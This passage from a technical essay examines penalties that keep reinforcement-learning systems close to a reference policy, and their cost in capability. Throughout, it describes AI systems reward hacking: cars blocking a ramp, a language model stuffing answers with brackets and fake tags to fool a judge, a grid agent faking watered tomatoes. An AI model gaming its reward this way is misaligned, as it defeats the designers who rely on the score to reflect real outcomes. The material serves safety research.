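Here χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. With both rewards in standard units, subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) under the reference policy. The remainder's average can therefore change by at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

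Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound for the same proxy gain is (0.9 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

Unlike Taylor's theorem, this one can guarantee an improvement, but not always. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but the right side of the formula never rises above zero.

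The assumption about correlation is also stronger than it looks. Suppose one point of harm at the hospital cancels one point of proxy score. Among orders A, B and C, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.99. Including D lowers it to −0.02, because D is harmful enough to outweigh the rest even though it is placed only once in 10,000 orders. The theorem then no longer applies. A sample of 1,000 orders has a 90 per cent chance of containing no D. If it contains none, the designers would measure a correlation of 0.99 and conclude they had a strong guarantee.

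The theorem therefore works best for errors common enough to appear in the data. For a rare disaster, Taylor's ratio limit requires less, because it depends only on the average harm.

### Results in four environments

Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish situations the system visited from those the reference policy visited. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and they used this estimate to reduce the system's reward during training.

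They tested the method in four realistic environments, each with a proxy that a system could exploit:

- In the traffic simulator, cars trained only to raise average speed stopped on the motorway's entry ramp and blocked everyone behind them, which let the main road flow faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, a policy set the level of lockdown. The proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
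- In the glucose simulator, a policy gave insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of their health.
- A small language model answered prompts. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better. The percentages are shares of the attainable gain, which is the difference in true reward between the reference policy and a system trained on the true reward. "Occupancy" counts both situations and actions.

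| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 (70%) | −12.20 (1%) | −73.4 (−3%) | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 (73%) | −12.29 (0%) | −74.8 (−8%) | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 (76%) | −11.73 (6%) | −48.9 (81%) | as for actions |
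| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 (84%) | −11.17 (11%) | −47.6 (86%) | as for actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from training on the proxy alone. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered most in glucose control, where action penalties produced no gain and occupancy penalties produced more than four fifths of the attainable gain. This fits the theory, since small errors in insulin doses build up over time. In traffic, all four methods did fairly well.

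The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence mattered less. When the researchers measured only the situations visited and not the actions, KL did better than chi-squared in two of the three simulators. KL captured 21 per cent of the attainable gain in the pandemic simulator, the best result there. Chi-squared captured only 7 per cent in the traffic simulator.

For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared divergence was mostly reliability. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's. The five models trained with the chi-squared penalty each won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons. Four of the five trained with the KL penalty did about as well, but the fifth had learned to exploit the proxy and won only 12 per cent. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The "true" reward was also just a better proxy,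 and the researchers found that a system could exploit it with enough training.

These experiments test measures of distance but provide little evidence about closeness to people, because only the pandemic reference policy drew directly on recorded human decisions. Even that policy mixed strategies that governments had used with others that researchers wrote by hand. The traffic reference policy copied a standard formula for human driving, the glucose one copied an automatic controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the language model's reference had been tuned on a public set of example answers.

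The table also shows each method at the setting that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who had only the proxy could not identify. In traffic, the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave a true reward of −1.15. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the cars went back to blocking the ramp and the true reward fell to −54.35. A penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −1.85, still better than the reference policy. When the right strength is unknown, it is much safer to start with a penalty that is too strong and loosen it while checking real outcomes.

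## What closeness costs in capability

A system can do better than people by dropping their mistakes or by adopting good actions that they rarely take. The KL penalty for adopting rare good actions is far larger than the very small penalty for dropping rare mistakes.

### The price of an unusual action

Always taking an action that people take with probability p adds ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence from human behaviour. Clinicians choose the better plan C in about one order in a hundred, so always choosing it adds 4.6 nats per order. A lifetime limit of 20 nats, which might be tight enough to prevent the switch to reward-seeking in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, would allow only four such orders.

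The best-known example of a good action that people rarely take is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Just after the match, DeepMind's owner, Google, estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the program's 37th move in the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

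A policy that always plays such a move diverges from human play by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Always placing order D produces the same divergence from clinicians' behaviour, because they place it once in 10,000 orders. A penalty based on rarity alone therefore can't distinguish a brilliant move from a disastrous prescription. With a penalty of β per nat, the ideal anchored policy plays move 37 more than half the time only if the move scores more than about 9.2β above the alternatives. A 0.1-quantilizer would play it at most one time in a thousand. To let a quantilizer play it every time, designers would have to set q to 0.0001, which allows expected harm to rise 10,000-fold.

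Google gave the same one-in-10,000 odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won, so a human can find such a move. But a player who found one in every game would add 9.2 nats of divergence per game, however good the moves were.

AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, and after three days of training it beat the version that had faced Lee by 100 games to 0. Abandoning human play was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas no rule defines success in a hospital that precisely. In Go, the proxy reward was the true reward, so a strange move could lose a game but could not cause a harm that the score left out.

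### What a small budget can buy

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. When someone or something can check answers reliably, a modest KL divergence is enough for a large improvement. The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its divergence from the reference policy is at most

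ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the distribution of u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n samples. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n samples, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Ties make it smaller.

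The table assumes a checker that always recognises a correct answer.

| Samples n | Highest KL divergence | Success if one answer in 100 is correct | Success if one in 10,000 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | almost 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | almost 100% | 63% |

If an answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, a system that picks the best of 10,000 samples finds it 63 per cent of the time, while diverging from the distribution it samples from by at most 8.2 nats. Finding the answer every time would require a divergence of 9.2 nats.

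Best-of-n sampling also satisfies the limit in Taylor's proof. It can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the n samples, and the probability of this is at most n times the answer's probability under the reference policy. The expected harm from the best of ten samples is therefore at most ten times the reference policy's, which is the same bound as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

The benefit of sampling depends on how the final draft is chosen. Suppose the hospital's system drafts ten orders and submits the one with the highest proxy score. It submits the shortcut B 40 per cent of the time and the disastrous order D one time in a thousand, so expected harm is 1.4 points, about nine times the clinicians'. If instead a specialist who can recognise plan C chooses from 100 drafts, the patient gets C 63 per cent of the time, and gets D only if all 100 drafts are D.

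### Where sampling runs out

Sampling replaces the loss in capability with the expense of more computing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's *coverage* by the average number of samples it needs to produce one optimal answer. If the model answers a prompt optimally with probability p, it needs 1/p samples on average. The rarity of an optimal answer in nats is −ln p, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. An answer at 9.2 nats takes about 10,000 samples, one at 20 nats takes about 485 million, and one at 50 nats takes about 5 × 10²¹, which nobody could afford.

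Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that better training algorithms cannot avoid this limitation in general. They study algorithms that learn by sampling from a language model, under a KL penalty with weight β. If the optimal policy under this penalty makes some answer K times as likely as the reference policy does, and rewards run up to R, any such algorithm may need at least about K samples, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller. Better exploration can reduce the number of reward evaluations an algorithm needs, but not the number of samples.

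Checking each step helps much more. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. Its chance of getting the whole proof right in one attempt is one in 10²⁰. If a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Foster and colleagues prove a similar saving, under further assumptions, for methods that explore one token at a time instead of one whole answer at a time.

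A system that always produced this proof would still diverge from the reference policy by 20 × ln 10 = 46 nats. A limit of 10 or 20 nats on the whole answer would rule it out, even though no single step is very unusual. Long reasoning therefore conflicts with a limit on total divergence, the kind Cohen and colleagues recommend for safety.

### Whether the price buys protection

An early and influential test of the KL penalty found that it gave no more protection than stopping training sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to maximise the proxies.

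As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and β is not the weight on the penalty. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value. Since the divergence is d², the gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times its best level. Under the second formula, for reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times the best level.

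When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning, the proxy reward at any given divergence rose, but the gold reward did not. The penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, which is useful to designers who don't know when to stop. The researchers warned that the result could depend heavily on their training settings, and their models were versions of GPT-3, which are now very old.

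A newer study, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), found more protection but also a clear loss of capability. It trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. In one version, a fixed rule compared each final answer with the correct one and checked its format. In the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer judged the response. The table gives accuracy on new problems, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

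| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and barely lowered the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this. Models that hacked the judge filled their answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags. So the penalty was worthwhile only when the reward was easy to fool.

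The same researchers also trained models to follow general instructions, using another language model's preferences, and stopped each run early based on its success rate during training. Even with early stopping, the KL penalty raised the 3B model's win rate against reference answers from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent. In this experiment, the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping achieved, contrary to what Gao and colleagues had found.

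Gradient regularization did better still in every column of the table, without using a reference policy. It penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the model's parameters. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks are often narrow peaks, where a slight change in behaviour loses the undeserved reward, while good behaviour keeps its reward under small changes. The penalty steers training away from these peaks.

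If this holds in larger models, designers could prevent some reward hacking without the loss of capability that closeness brings. But the formal argument covers continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. A hack that works just as well in many variations would also avoid the penalty. The hospital's disastrous order could be a hack of this kind if the proxy overrated it at every dose.

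### When no single strength works

A penalty has to be weak enough to allow a real improvement and strong enough to prevent a hack, and sometimes no strength does both. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato.

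They compared three policies in each world: a safe one that had stopped learning, a hacking one trained on the observed reward, and an ideal one trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its observed reward minus λ times its distance from the safe policy, measured by occupancy. Then they asked whether any value of λ would rank the ideal policy first.

Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its distance from the safe policy. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if

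λ < (J_ideal − J_safe) / D_ideal

If the hacking policy is further away than the ideal one, the ideal policy beats it only if

λ > (J_hack − J_ideal) / (D_hack − D_ideal)

If the hack earns more and is no further away, no λ can work. The table gives the share of ten training runs in which some λ worked. The researchers made the policies partly random, either by choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value ("soft") or by acting at random 5 per cent of the time.

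| Policies and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no run had a workable λ.

The hospital has the same problem. The clinicians' own habits have an average proxy score of 5.17 at zero divergence, always choosing plan C scores 7 at 4.6 nats, and always choosing plan D scores 10 at 9.2 nats. The penalty must be below 0.40 points per nat for plan C to beat the clinicians' habits, but above 0.65 for it to beat plan D, so no penalty makes plan C the best choice. The shortcut also beats plan C whatever the penalty, because it scores higher (8) at a lower divergence (3.0 nats).

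These comparisons involve fixed policies, but training under a penalty can also find a mixture that improves on the reference without reaching the ideal, as it did with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties in traffic and glucose control. Opryshko and colleagues therefore show that a penalty can rule out reaching the ideal, but not that it can rule out smaller improvements.

Their own method needs no safe policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and scores both forecasts by what it currently values. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Agents using this method matched agents trained on the true reward in all seven test environments. However, the method needs early data free of hacks, because it offers no protection if the agent has already learned to value a hack.

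### Penalising only doubtful answers

Another way to lose less capability is to apply the penalty only where the reward is likely to be wrong. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators, which can learn to satisfy a score for legible text by producing noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds. It treats an image as suspect if the proxy reward ranks it much higher than two other reward models do on average. Penalising only the most suspect 10 per cent or so of images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

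At the hospital, a second score that rated plan D poorly would let the designers penalise D heavily without penalising plan C. The method fails if all the scores share the same error, which is likely if the same people built them or trained them on the same records.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes staying close only to the reference model's correct answers. Suppose a model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 100 per cent without changing the mix of correct answers. The ordinary KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but the proposed measure is zero because it compares the two models only on answers that pass a check. The protection this measure offers depends entirely on that check. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, the verifier accepted hacks, so the measure would have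 counted them as correct answers to preserve.

### How developers train reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, have mostly weakened the KL penalty, removed it, or changed the reference model it compares against. They can often check final answers automatically, so they have less need for a penalty that guards against a faulty reward.

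*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason from rewards for giving correct answers and following the required format. The developers did not first train it on human worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They kept a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

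The developers addressed reward hacking mainly by limiting their use of rewards that a model could hack. They used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. The final version also had to be helpful in general conversation, so they did use learned rewards to train it, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to hacking.

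*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system, drops the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, adds that keeping a copy of the reference model in memory takes too much computing. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also removed the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

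A model's moving far from its reference justifies dropping the penalty only if staying close never offered any protection. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a better reason to drop it. A learned reward model is reliable only near the answers it trained on, and the penalty keeps the system being trained near those answers. If a program can check every answer, the reward is equally reliable everywhere, and the penalty may only slow the learning. But this argument applies only to what the program checks. A final answer can be correct even if the reasoning was dishonest, or if an agent with access to a computer did something harmful while producing it.

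Removing the penalty can also reduce capability. *APO* (2025) reports that a model for text and images learned visual mathematics faster without it. But later in training, the unpenalised model's performance declined while the penalised model's kept rising, and the unpenalised model did consistently worse on general tests. The paper attributes this to the unpenalised model losing earlier knowledge. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a common training method fail when rewards were rare, with errors increasing during training. That penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself, so it helped by stabilising training rather than by keeping the model close to human behaviour.

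### What a reset gives up

Replacing the reference model during training solves a problem that Huang and colleagues prove can occur with a fixed reference. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the best possible reward, but a weak penalty can't stop training from moving probability from the best answer to fairly good ones. The average reward rises while the best answer becomes exponentially rare, and training can then take exponentially long to recover it, even if the base model gave the best answer about one time in six.

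A sequence of strong penalties avoids this. Suppose a model answers correctly one time in six and correct answers earn one point. Reaching 99 per cent accuracy in one round requires a penalty weight of β = 0.16. With three rounds, each anchored to the result of the last, β can be three times as large, and each round makes a smaller and easier change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using the same combination of penalty and resets to keep long training runs stable and stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform.

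Resets can also produce better models. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a 1B model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but made almost no difference to a 1.5B model from another family.

However, each reset also lets the policy move further from the original reference. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training for i rounds with penalty weight β gives the same policy as one round with weight β/i, because each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the hospital example, where β = 1, the policy moves away from the original reference quickly.

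| Rounds | A: ordinary | B: shortcut | C: better plan | D: disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 49% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 85% | 2.3% | 9.2% | 93 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 55% | 0.5% | 44% | 444 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 0.1% | 86% | 856 |

The system stayed close to its latest reference in every round, but by the fourth round it placed the disastrous order most of the time. DeepSeek's schedule divides the training run into 26 such rounds. Calling a system trained with many resets "KL-anchored" is therefore misleading if the term suggests that the system stays close to human behaviour.

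Resets do give designers time to notice a problem. After the first round, a test of 1,000 orders would almost certainly contain at least one D order, whereas 1,000 of the clinicians' orders usually contain none. If reviewers examine the system before each reset and can recognise a disaster, they can stop before the second round. The reviewers then provide the protection, and the penalty helps by keeping each change small enough to inspect.

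### Whether training goes beyond the reference

Developers could find out in advance what a trained system might do by sampling many answers from the reference model, but only if reinforcement learning makes the model's existing good answers more frequent rather than creating new abilities.

A rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether training gave a model new correct answers or made it give existing ones more often. If DeepSeek's base model had a 15.6 per cent chance on every competition problem, it would solve 93 per cent of them at least once in 16 tries, so a rise to 77.9 per cent could come entirely from answers it already gave sometimes. If it instead always solved 15.6 per cent of the problems and never solved the rest, its average would be the same, but most of the rise would come from new answers.

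A better test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models solved more problems when both had many. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer, with a KL penalty and resets, and found some tasks that the trained model could solve but the base model could not, no matter how many attempts it had.

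Both results can be right, because prolonged training can build a new ability out of steps the base model already takes sometimes. For example, nobody would find the 20-step proof by sampling whole proofs, but a model trained on checked steps could learn to produce it reliably. The same is true of a harmful sequence made of ordinary steps, so even heavy sampling of the reference model may not reveal what the trained system will do.

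### Where human-likeness improves performance

Closeness can raise performance when success depends on what other people expect. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road where people keep right 99 times in 100. Cars that learn only by driving among copies of themselves might settle on either side, since both work equally well. Always keeping left diverges from human behaviour by 4.6 nats and always keeping right by 0.01, so even a tiny penalty on divergence favours the human convention. The cars give up no reward by following it, and they avoid a crash when they meet a human driver.

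The board game Diplomacy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Seven players compete for territory, but nobody can get far without help from others, so a player has to anticipate what people will do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for the version without messages. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human players, using records of their games. The agent planned moves to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for departing from that model, and it trained by playing against itself under the same penalty.

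Two versions of a Diplomacy agent designed to stay close to human play competed in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a standard measure of skill. This is strong evidence that an agent can stay close to human play and still beat people, but not that it is harmless, because good human players of Diplomacy betray their allies.

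Cornelisse and colleagues' driving results fit this pattern. Their anchor cut collisions with human traffic by two thirds, but the cars left the road more often. Driving as other people expect helps a car avoid collisions but doesn't help it stay on the road. The benefit also depends on copying the right people in the right conditions. In Koeberle and colleagues' roundabout study, adding imitation increased collisions when the other cars could react.

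People also need to understand a system's work before they can check it. DeepSeek's first reasoning model produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. The developers trained the next version on examples in a more human style and added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance but made its reasoning more readable. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if it helps a reader find the remaining mistakes.

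The hospital could treat these considerations separately. Nurses and pharmacists read and act on each order, so the system should use the units, layout and timing they expect. This also makes a strange dose easier to spot. The choice between the ordinary order and plan C depends on how patients recover. Staying close to the clinicians' habits is a reasonable precaution in that choice while nobody knows whether plan C is safe, but once a trial has shown that patients do better on it, staying close only withholds the better treatment.
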